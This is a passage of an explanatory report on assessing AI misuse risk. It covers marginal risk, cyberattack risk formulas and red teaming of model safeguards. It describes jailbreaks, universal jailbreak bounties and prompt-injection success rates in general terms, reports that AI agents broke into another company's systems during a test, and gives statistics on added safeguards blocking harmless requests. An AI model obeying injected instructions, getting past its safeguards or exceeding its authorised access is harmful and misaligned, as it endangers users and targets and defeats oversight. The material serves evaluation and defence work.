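With a different model and a harder target, the state team could benefit more than the novice. Suppose the model finds unknown flaws in well-maintained firewalls, but many of its reports are wrong, and the target's staff watch their network closely. A novice can't tell which reports are right, and a clumsy first attempt sets off an alarm. The state team has specialists who can check the reports and know how to stay hidden, but it had few usable flaws before. If its chance of getting in rises from 10% to 50%, and its chances at the later steps stay at 80% and 90%, its overall chance rises from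 about 7% to 36%, while the novice's stays close to zero.

A threat model should include how reliable the attacker needs the model to be. NIST points out that an attacker debugging an exploit on a private copy of the target can let the model try many times. Against a closely monitored system, the attacker might need the first attempt to work.

### Marginal risk

Comparing what each attacker could do with and without the model gives the marginal risk, which NIST defines as the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. A model that explains how to do something harmful adds little risk if the same people could already do it with a search engine and ordinary software.

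In an example from NIST, a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If nothing else changes, the harm from that kind of attack rises by 25%, and this increase is the marginal risk. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because additional victims may be harder to attack, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract more attackers.

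How much risk a model seems to add depends on the baseline. NIST tells developers to account for the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. Murray and colleagues use a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Suppose five successive models each raise the risk by 20% over its previous level. No single release looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but after the fifth, the risk is about 2.5 times what it was without AI (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Comparing a model with existing ones is useful for deciding on one release, since holding it back achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable model. But a developer that makes only this comparison can overlook a large cumulative increase.

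*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, treats marginal risk as a change in how far an actor is from being able to cause harm. Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder that leads to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. A higher gate means a more difficult task, not necessarily a more damaging one. The rungs are resources such as expertise, money, materials and staff. Actors start with some rungs in place, and AI can add others.

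Musheno's ladder is illustrative and contains no measurements. It helps assessors ask what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model eases, how much that changes the speed, scale or reliability of the attack, and what still stands in the way. Musheno also asks whether the same ability would help defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them, which may offset part of the added risk.

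Even with a model's help, someone attempting a biological attack would, in broad terms, have to plan the work, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory, and then produce and release an agent. A novice lacks something at every stage, and written advice helps most with planning. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with the model would be about 34%, rather than 47%, because odds differ from probabilities. Someone with a feasible protocol must still do the laboratory work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect of model access on whether novices completed its core sequence of tasks.

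Musheno thinks AI may make a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider more capable. CSIS describes 2026 research in which scientists used AI models of genetic sequences to design thousands of candidate bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project depended on expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice without that staff and equipment could do little with the design models.

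### The routes nobody wrote down

Critics can reasonably object that a threat model contains only what its authors imagined, and that they lack data on the attackers who matter most. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An analyst who relies on detected cases will therefore underestimate what states can do and how often they do it. The experts also agreed much less about what is feasible at OC4 and OC5 than at the lower levels. In biology and chemistry, much of the relevant information is secret, and NIST notes that developers may not have access to anyone who knows it. A threat model can also omit whole categories of actor. A list of human attackers would not have included the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in July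 2026.

Where data are missing, analysts can ask experts for estimates in a structured way. In the procedure Murray and colleagues use, each expert first makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the estimates, each expert revises, and the researchers combine the revised answers. For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The procedure aims to reduce overconfidence, and it makes disagreements visible.

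The same researchers tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but they tested only one person, and a wrong number is easier to spot than a missing scenario. If all the experts have overlooked the same thing, discussion won't correct it.

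Publishing the assumptions lets more people look for mistakes. A hospital security manager, for example, might notice that the analysts have assumed better backups than most hospitals keep. NIST encourages developers to publish their full analysis where possible and, where it is too sensitive, at least their methods, data sources or open questions. Outside criticism would be most valuable in the same cases where secrecy is justified. Government agencies can study some of these cases in classified settings, though the public then can't check the results.

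Analysts can also revise a threat model when they learn about real cases. NIST asks developers to compare their earlier predictions with the effects of similar models after release. This is easier when the predictions are numerical. If analysts predicted that damage would rise tenfold and the annual figures hardly change, they know that part of the threat model needs review, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong. Revision works best for frequent and visible crimes. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons puts an upper limit on the risk. However, that limit reflects past conditions, which a new AI model may change.

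None of this prompts analysts to think of new routes to harm. To find new routes, NIST recommends war games, studies of major past attacks, and giving experts early versions of a model to experiment with, without a fixed task. Several of the costliest cyberattacks in history, for instance, involved worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. Analysts therefore have good reason to include worms in their scenarios.

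The objection is weakest for ordinary cybercrime, where analysts have many cases to learn from, and strongest for secret state operations and for harms that have never happened. Given the objection, a developer can't infer that a model is safe from its passing a test for every scenario in a threat model, but the threat model can still be a good guide to which tests to run.

### Choosing tests and interpreting them

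A capability score is hard to interpret without knowing who would use the ability, for what, and what has been stopping them. Neither red teaming nor monitoring can supply that information. NIST suggests deriving the details of a test from the misuse scenario. If the scenario involves amateurs, the testers can recruit amateurs and see how much the model helps them. If it involves an autonomous agent, they should let the model run with little supervision. The scenario also determines which defences the test network needs and how difficult the tasks should be, since finding a common flaw in a website is far easier than finding a flaw in a hardened operating system.

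In the manufacturer example, success on AISI's range The Last Ones is evidence that a model could reach the server that holds the designs. Because the range starts the model inside an unmonitored network, success there is little evidence of whether the model could get in or copy the files out unnoticed. If most amateurs fail at initial entry, according to the threat model, even a perfect score on The Last Ones doesn't show that the model could help them past that step, and the developer's next test should start outside the network.

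Threat modelling can also identify tests that are not worth paying for. If every actor on the list can already complete a step quickly with free software, measuring the model's skill at that step will reveal little about the added risk. The money would be better spent testing the model on steps where attackers still fail.

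## How is a test score turned into an estimate of harm?

Once a threat model has identified the steps where attackers fail, testers can measure whether an AI model gets them past those steps. A developer deciding whether to release the model also wants to know how much more damage would follow, which a score on a set of hacking challenges doesn't measure. In 2025 two teams published methods for estimating consequences from test results, both developed using cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's framework estimates where AI could cut an attacker's costs. The method from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, estimates expected damage in dollars per year.

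### Attack chains and the ATT&CK catalogue

Both teams divide attacks into steps, using lists that cybersecurity specialists already had. The attack chain devised by the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven:

1. Reconnaissance: studying the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the malicious code or message.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: using a flaw to make the code run.
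5. Installation: securing a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: sending instructions to the planted code.
7. Actions on objectives: stealing files, for example, or shutting down a service.

The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which is based on observed attacks, is more detailed. It lists 14 tactics, meaning things an attacker needs to achieve, such as initial access to a network or lateral movement from one machine to another. Under each tactic it lists techniques, such as emailing a malicious attachment to gain initial access.

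Testers can use such a list to check which parts of an attack their tests cover. The DeepMind team found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected how attackers do reconnaissance, avoid detection and keep access after a break-in.

### What AI does to the cost of an attack

Well-resourced groups have carried out most complex cyberattacks, because some stages take months of expert labour. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main cybersecurity danger from advanced AI is that it could make those stages cheap. They propose to track this danger the way statisticians track inflation, by choosing a representative basket of attacks and measuring how the cost of carrying them out changes as models improve.

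To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. The attempts included requests for help with researching published flaws, writing more persuasive fraudulent emails and automating the theft of data from hijacked Gmail accounts. The researchers then picked seven typical attack chains that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

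- phishing, which tricks people with fake messages
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

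One of the main sources covers how known hacking groups used Google's Gemini models. It describes requests from attackers Google could identify, which may differ from what other attackers ask of other models.

To find the expensive phases, ten offensive security specialists at Google then estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated the working days and direct expenses for each phase, assuming an expert of median skill at Google working without AI. The team valued the labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

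Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. At those averages, an AI model that halved the cost of weaponization would cut the cost of an attack by about 18%, and a group with a fixed budget could mount about 22% more attacks. Halving the cost of installation, which took 3% of the resources, would save less than 2%. The dollar averages can depend heavily on a single attack. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

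Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 turns at each challenge, with one command per turn. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws, where it often fell back on generic strategies. The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

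The score dates from March 2025, and newer models have since surpassed it, as AISI's results for Mythos Preview show. The more lasting contribution is the procedure, which ties each test to a stage of an attack that has historically required a lot of resources from attackers.

The last part of that procedure is still rough. Rodriguez and colleagues want to score each model on how much it reduces attackers' costs, based on time saved, reliability, the expertise the user still needs and how easily the attacker can repeat the task on other targets. They have published solve rates and a heat map of where costs might drop, but no estimate of the days or dollars saved. Solving 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection does not mean saving 40% of the cost of avoiding it, since an attacker may have to check the model's work and deal with its mistakes. Even an exact estimate of the saving would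 not show how many people would take advantage of it or how much damage they would do.

### The risk formula

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, include those missing quantities. Their risk model for each type of attack multiplies four factors:

Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

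The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every essential step. The following example uses invented numbers for a three-step attack.

| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each | Probability of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 5 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | $1 million | $100 million |
| AI raises the middle step to 0.6 | 200 | 5 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 | $1 million | $150 million |
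| 100 more attackers join in | 300 | 5 | 0.15 | $1 million | $225 million |
| Safeguards stop 40% of attempts | 300 | 3 | 0.15 | $1 million | $135 million |

The safeguards reduce expected damage by $90 million, but the total is still 35% higher than it was without AI. A capability test is most directly relevant to the second row. It provides evidence that the middle step has become easier, but not that 100 more people will try.

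If attackers had already succeeded at the middle step 95% of the time, a model that never failed at it would have raised the damage by only about 5% (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05). A perfect test score can therefore mean a large increase in harm or almost none, depending on how often attackers succeed without the model.

If a model only saves the attacker time at such a step, DeepMind's cost measure would show the saving directly, whereas in the SaferAI formula it appears as more attempts per attacker. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because a cost estimate has to convert time, money and knowledge into one unit, but they consider the two approaches complementary.

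### Multiplying the steps correctly

The probabilities in the product have to be conditional, which means that each is the chance of completing a step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Attackers who have broken into a network are probably more skilled than those who failed, or have found a weaker target, so they are more likely to succeed at the next step. An analyst who used the success rate of all attackers for every step would underestimate the total.

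Sometimes an attacker has two ways to complete a step. If they are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). With chances of 0.3 and 0.2, that is 0.44. If trying one rules out the other, analysts have to model the attacker's choice instead. For example, having an insider copy files to a memory stick may expose the operation and make it impossible to steal them covertly over the network.

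For simplicity, the team treats every step as a complete success or failure. In a real attack, an intruder can succeed at one step but make a later one harder, for example by leaving traces when breaking in.

### From scenario to estimate

The SaferAI method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario, using the ATT&CK tactics whose failure would ruin the attack.
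3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the value of each factor when attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, which are test results that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given test result.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total damage.

One of the team's scenarios concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steal the firm's data, then encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. The baseline estimate is 10 gangs × 200 attempts per gang each year × a 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, or about $102 million a year.

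The probability of 0.064 comes from multiplying the probabilities of steps that are each fairly likely to succeed. The estimates are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for the final encryption. The product of those five is about 11%, and the remaining steps, such as collecting the data, reduce it to 6.4%.

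The number of gangs is much less certain. The researchers started with about 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and assumed that some 200 were gangs of the right size. They estimated that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

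The damage figure combines $650,000 in recovery costs with an average ransom of $165,000 per victim, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Other published averages for ransom payments are as high as $3.9 million. As a check, the team calculated that the baseline implies about $20 million a year in ransoms, a plausible share of the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. This check can reveal a very large error in the baseline, but not an error of a factor of two or three.

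### From a test result to a probability

To connect test results to the formula, the team asks experts to imagine that attackers have full access to a model that reliably solves every task up to a given one but usually fails at harder tasks. The experts then estimate the value of a factor in the formula. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating capability to risk. The team can then place a new model on the curve without asking the experts again.

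The tasks came from two public tests, Cybench, which is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team used BountyBench for factors such as getting into the network, and Cybench for factors such as encrypting files. It also used Cybench for ransom negotiations, but acknowledged that neither test suits that step.

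Placing a model on the curve requires a single level of ability, but real models can miss easy tasks and solve harder ones. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent that had detected five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. The team added those ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to detect the fourteen easiest flaws and nothing harder. The agent had detected only two of those fourteen, plus three much harder ones.

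Trials that compare attackers with and without AI would be better evidence than a curve based on judgement. But such trials are expensive, their results apply only to the models tested, and no one can recruit a leading state hacking unit to take part. There are also no verifiable data that connect a benchmark score to success in real attacks, so experts have to use their judgement to estimate the connection.

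For the small-firm ransomware scenario, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. As in the procedure already described, they gave individual estimates before and after a group discussion. Each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability.

A hacking test can settle little of what the experts disagreed about. Some thought AI would bring in newcomers, who could reuse old ransomware code that anyone can obtain. Others replied that the main barrier is joining an established operation (LockBit demanded a deposit of one bitcoin) and having a name that victims take seriously. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

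For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and asked for estimates from each. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

### Combining uncertain estimates

Each expert gives a range for each of the ten factors, so the researchers combine the estimates using Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. For the small-firm ransomware scenario, it did this 100,000 times with the simulated experts' estimates. Drawing all the values from the same expert each time keeps related views together. For example, someone who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect it to make them more successful, and mixing different experts' answers would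 hide that link.

The spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly damage. If, hypothetically, 10% of the draws exceed $1 billion, then on the experts' judgement there is a 10% chance that the true yearly average is above $1 billion. This is different from expecting damage to exceed $1 billion in one year out of ten.

The width of a range can change the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the team fits a curve with this average:

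Mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of attempts is 200 and the limits are 50 and 650, the mean is 250, because the range extends further above 200 than below it. If another estimator has the same best guess but sets the limits at 150 and 250, the mean is 200, which is 20% lower. If the means of three factors each fall by 20% in this way, the estimated damage falls by almost half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), even though the best guesses are unchanged.

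### Results for nine kinds of attack

The team estimated damage at two levels of AI capability. The first was roughly the level of October 2025, represented by results from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second was a hypothetical model that could solve the hardest tasks in both tests. The table gives the simulated experts' results for the first level. OC1 to OC5 are RAND's levels of attacker capacity, from amateurs to the most capable states.

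| Attacker | Attack | Estimated effect of AI on yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords | Rise |
| OC2 | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Rise |
| OC3 | Denial of service against banks and other businesses | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | Rise |
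| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fall |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity utility | Rise |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity utility | Rise |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Fall |

The two declines are surprising, since an attacker who finds AI unhelpful can stop using it. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean as just described. The declines are therefore partly an artefact of the method, and they are weak evidence that AI reduces these risks.

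No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The team divided the increase among the factors by comparing the logarithms of their multipliers. In the invented example, AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.5 and the number of attackers also grew 1.5-fold, so each accounts for half the increase. Subtraction would attribute more to the new attackers ($75 million against $50 million) only because they were counted second.

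The factor that contributed most differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. If these findings hold up, a developer can't measure one factor, such as success at hacking tasks, and assume that the total risk changes with it.

For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, with the simulated estimates within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities together compounds these gaps, so if one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are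 each half the other's, its total is one-eighth as large.

### How far to trust the numbers

The human sample was small. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's should usually give a wider range, but only some experts did this consistently, and others hardly did it at all. One appears to have ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Ransomware is the only one of the nine scenarios with human uplift estimates to compare with the simulated ones, so we can't tell whether the gap found there recurs in the other eight.

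The baseline is uncertain because the data behind it are poor, which better experts could not fix. Criminals don't publish their failed attempts, victims often keep successful attacks quiet, and published figures for the same quantity differ widely. An error in the baseline affects the dollar totals most. It affects the proportional increase from AI less, unless the error is in a step's starting probability, which determines how much further that probability can rise.

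The method's simplifications push its estimates in different directions. The team raised the estimate by assuming that attackers had full access to the AI model and that defenders did not respond with new measures. The formula could include a factor for access, but the researchers left it out because determined users could still get around safeguards. Other simplifications lower the estimate, because the method handles rare catastrophes poorly and does not count extra attackers who join in when success becomes more likely. No one knows which simplifications matter more, so the totals cannot be treated as upper or lower bounds.

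The method is also hard to apply to attacks that don't yet happen. If no amateur now attacks uranium-processing equipment, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift gives zero, so the experts would have to guess an absolute number instead. Biological weapons raise a similar problem, and analysts in that field have worked from hypothetical results. Righetti and Halstead, cited by Murray and colleagues, estimated how much more likely a deliberately caused epidemic would become if, for example, AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza.

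Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as judging which risks to deal with first. Those comparisons also need care, because in two of the nine scenarios the direction of the change depended partly on how wide the simulated experts' ranges were.

The team doesn't trust its own dollar figures, but it argues for publishing them because explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree and correct one another. The ransomware results support this. The human and simulated experts gave similar chances of success for each step but very different figures for how many gangs would attack, how often and at what cost. Another hacking benchmark would do little to resolve that disagreement, but better records of criminal groups and their failed attacks would do more.

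## What does red teaming find that a capability test does not?

Murray and colleagues calculated the damage from AI-assisted attacks as if the attackers had full use of the model. Most attackers have to use it through a product that refuses some requests, filters answers and bans accounts. Red teaming tests how well these safeguards stop people or programs acting as adversaries.

OpenAI used ExploitBench both to measure GPT-6 Astra's capability and to test its safeguards. The benchmark measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% under the looser restrictions meant for vetted security professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers attacked the safeguarded model with jailbreaks they already knew about, which are techniques for getting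 past a model's safeguards, they got no qualifying exploit. OpenAI's red team then searched for new jailbreaks and found some that did extract help with developing exploits, so the company added further protections. The benchmark score shows that Astra has the ability, and the attacks add evidence about whether someone can get access to it through the product.

### What the term covers

Red teaming began in the military and moved into cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins to find weak defences, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). AI companies use the term for several kinds of work. In one, experts question the model, which overlaps with capability testing. In another, the team assumes that the model has dangerous knowledge and tries to extract it despite refusals and filters. In a third, the team simulates a whole attack on a finished product, including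 the accounts, tools and stored data around the model.

The US government's 2023 executive order on AI defined red teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). The flaws can include discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour as well as openings for misuse. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it red-teamed a model unless the company also describes what the team attacked.

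Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 products, tries to imitate real attacks on complete systems, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that most AI red teaming is much narrower, looking for flaws in a single model and overlooking problems that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers two such problems that a team attacking the model one conversation at a time would not find: harmful tasks split among several accounts, and the theft of vetted customers' accounts.

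### A fixed test and an adaptive search

Capability testers choose their tasks in advance, whereas a red team starts with a goal, such as getting dangerous help from the system, and can change its approach after every refusal. Bengio and colleagues see this ability to adapt to the particular system as a key advantage over benchmarks.

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals in both ways, without the product's additional filters. For the fixed test, attack programs generated a set of prompts, and OpenAI counted how many each model refused. Astra refused 98.2% of the severe biological prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the programs generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. New attacks designed to defeat Astra would be a fairer test.

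In the adaptive test, the attacker reads each answer and adjusts its next message. OpenAI gives the attacker a number of attempts, *n*, and counts the model as successful only if it provides no unsafe help in any of them. If the model resists each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, then:

P(model resists every attempt) = rⁿ

A model that resists 99% of attempts has a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model with a high refusal rate in a fixed test can therefore be vulnerable to a persistent attacker, and one who learns from each failure may succeed even more often.

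A search can also turn up failures that nobody thought to include in a test. Specialists find some of these, but *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, recommends inviting the public to join the search because people without attack training use systems in ways that experts don't anticipate. They may, for example, notice that a system fails in a particular language or culture. Developers can add each failure they learn about to a fixed set of tests and run that set on every later model. OpenAI used this method, called regression testing, to check that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked.

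### Planning the exercise

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team AI systems, found that teams typically form a hypothesis about the risk, design a strategy, carry out the attacks and then propose repairs. Decisions at each step affect how many failures the team finds and what those failures mean.

A red team first decides which attacker to imitate. A novice with an ordinary account and a professional with weeks to spare will probably find different weaknesses. If the threat model is about novices, a weakness that took a specialist team a month to find may matter little.

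**Access.** For a test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI far more than a customer gets: unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections and enforcement so that AISI could examine others separately. Such access helps a team find more weaknesses in the same time, but it also makes the attack easier than it would be for an outsider, who might lose an account halfway through.

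What a red team finds depends on time, budget and tools. A team that stops after a day will miss anything that takes a week to find. Software that generates attacks lets the team try many more, and giving the model tools creates new ways for it to cause harm.

Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so it is less concerned about a single bad answer that gets past one layer of protection. Testers set different thresholds for how many requests a universal jailbreak must work on. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, requires success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For the main prize in a 2026 OpenAI bounty, one prompt had to work on all five questions. A prompt that worked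 on four of them (80%) would have met FAR.AI's threshold but not won the prize.

To rate the severity of a jailbreak, OpenAI's outside testers first check how much forbidden material it unlocks. If it unlocks any, they measure how much worse the model performs while the jailbreak is in use. For cyberattacks, they measure this on part of ExploitBench, then on all of it. A jailbreak that made the model agree to everything but write useless code would get a low rating.

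**Repair and retest.** After the developer repairs the system, the red team tries the old attacks again, along with variations on them. *Organization Matters* found that when the staff who build the defences see the list of risk categories early, they often strengthen the system against those categories before the red team attacks. This may make the system safer, but finding few failures in those categories is then weaker evidence of how it would cope with an attack nobody had listed.

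### Three exercises

AISI has a permanent red team. Its leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the team tries hard to get answers a model should never give. It took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. The team reports its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problems and tells AISI what it did. In a larger project, AISI tested biological safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. Specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards. AISI reports that the tests at the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to a universal jailbreak.

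OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with both automated attacks and outside teams. In one part of the automated search, generating Astra's answers took about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking programs. The outside teams came from four private firms and used both people and software. They could see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

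OpenAI's own team did find new jailbreaks. It could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which may explain the difference. The outside firms may also have tested a version that OpenAI had already repaired, or found weaker failures that the severity criteria excluded. If OpenAI had published only the outside firms' result, the safeguards would have looked stronger to readers than the internal search showed.

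SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also checked for refusals of harmless requests. Without that check, a system could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so the added protection also blocked more legitimate requests.

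Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five biological questions with a single prompt, starting from a new conversation and without triggering moderation. Partial success could earn a smaller payment. Applicants needed experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity, and testing ran for three months from 28 April. The bounty covered the model only in OpenAI's desktop coding application, not in the ordinary chatbot.

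A bounty can attract people whose methods the company's own staff would never have tried, and the company pays only for results. But the organisers usually don't know how many hours the losing entrants spent, so they can't calculate how hard the safeguards were to defeat. An unclaimed prize is also ambiguous, because the people most able to win may have decided $25,000 was too little for the work.

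### Effort per failure

Testers expect that a determined attacker will eventually get past almost any safeguard. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning, the technique behind all current large models. It therefore aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Testers can measure progress by dividing their effort by the number of failures they found. If three people each work 40 hours and find four separate failures between them, the effort is 30 hours per failure.

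This average can hide large differences within one product. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead said that his team took about 5 hours to defeat one model's safeguards on a narrow category of biological misuse, but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributed the gap to companies choosing to invest in safeguards for a few kinds of request. The effort needed to defeat safeguards on biological weapons therefore can't be used as an estimate for fraud.

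For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker with its software would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would probably cost more than $14,000. It found one for each of the other two models, at an estimated cost of $58 for one and under $300 for the other. These differences suggest that a careful developer can protect its own model, but attackers can still use a competitor's.

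These prices measure how hard the failures are to find with one method, not how much harm the answers could do. They include payments for use of the models but not the cost of developing the attack software. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI used roughly 1,500 combined attacks and deliberately left out adaptive ones, in which the attacker learns from each refusal. FAR.AI found that for some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so the prices for such an attacker would presumably be lower.

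The measured success rate of an attack depends on whether testers count single attempts or repeated ones. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its own user. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. Repetition explains part of the gap, because if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). The rest probably reflects differences between the two sets of attacks and scenarios.

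### When the team finds nothing

Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. Red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources, and they may overlook whole classes of risk.

An unsuccessful search may rule out very little. Suppose a team works for 300 hours and finds nothing, and that failures turn up at a constant average rate. The team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ 300, or one failure per 100 hours. If the true rate were just under that limit, 1,000 people who each spent an hour on the product after release would find about ten failures. The limit doesn't apply if some of those people know a method the team never tried, because the calculation assumes that they search in the same way as the team.

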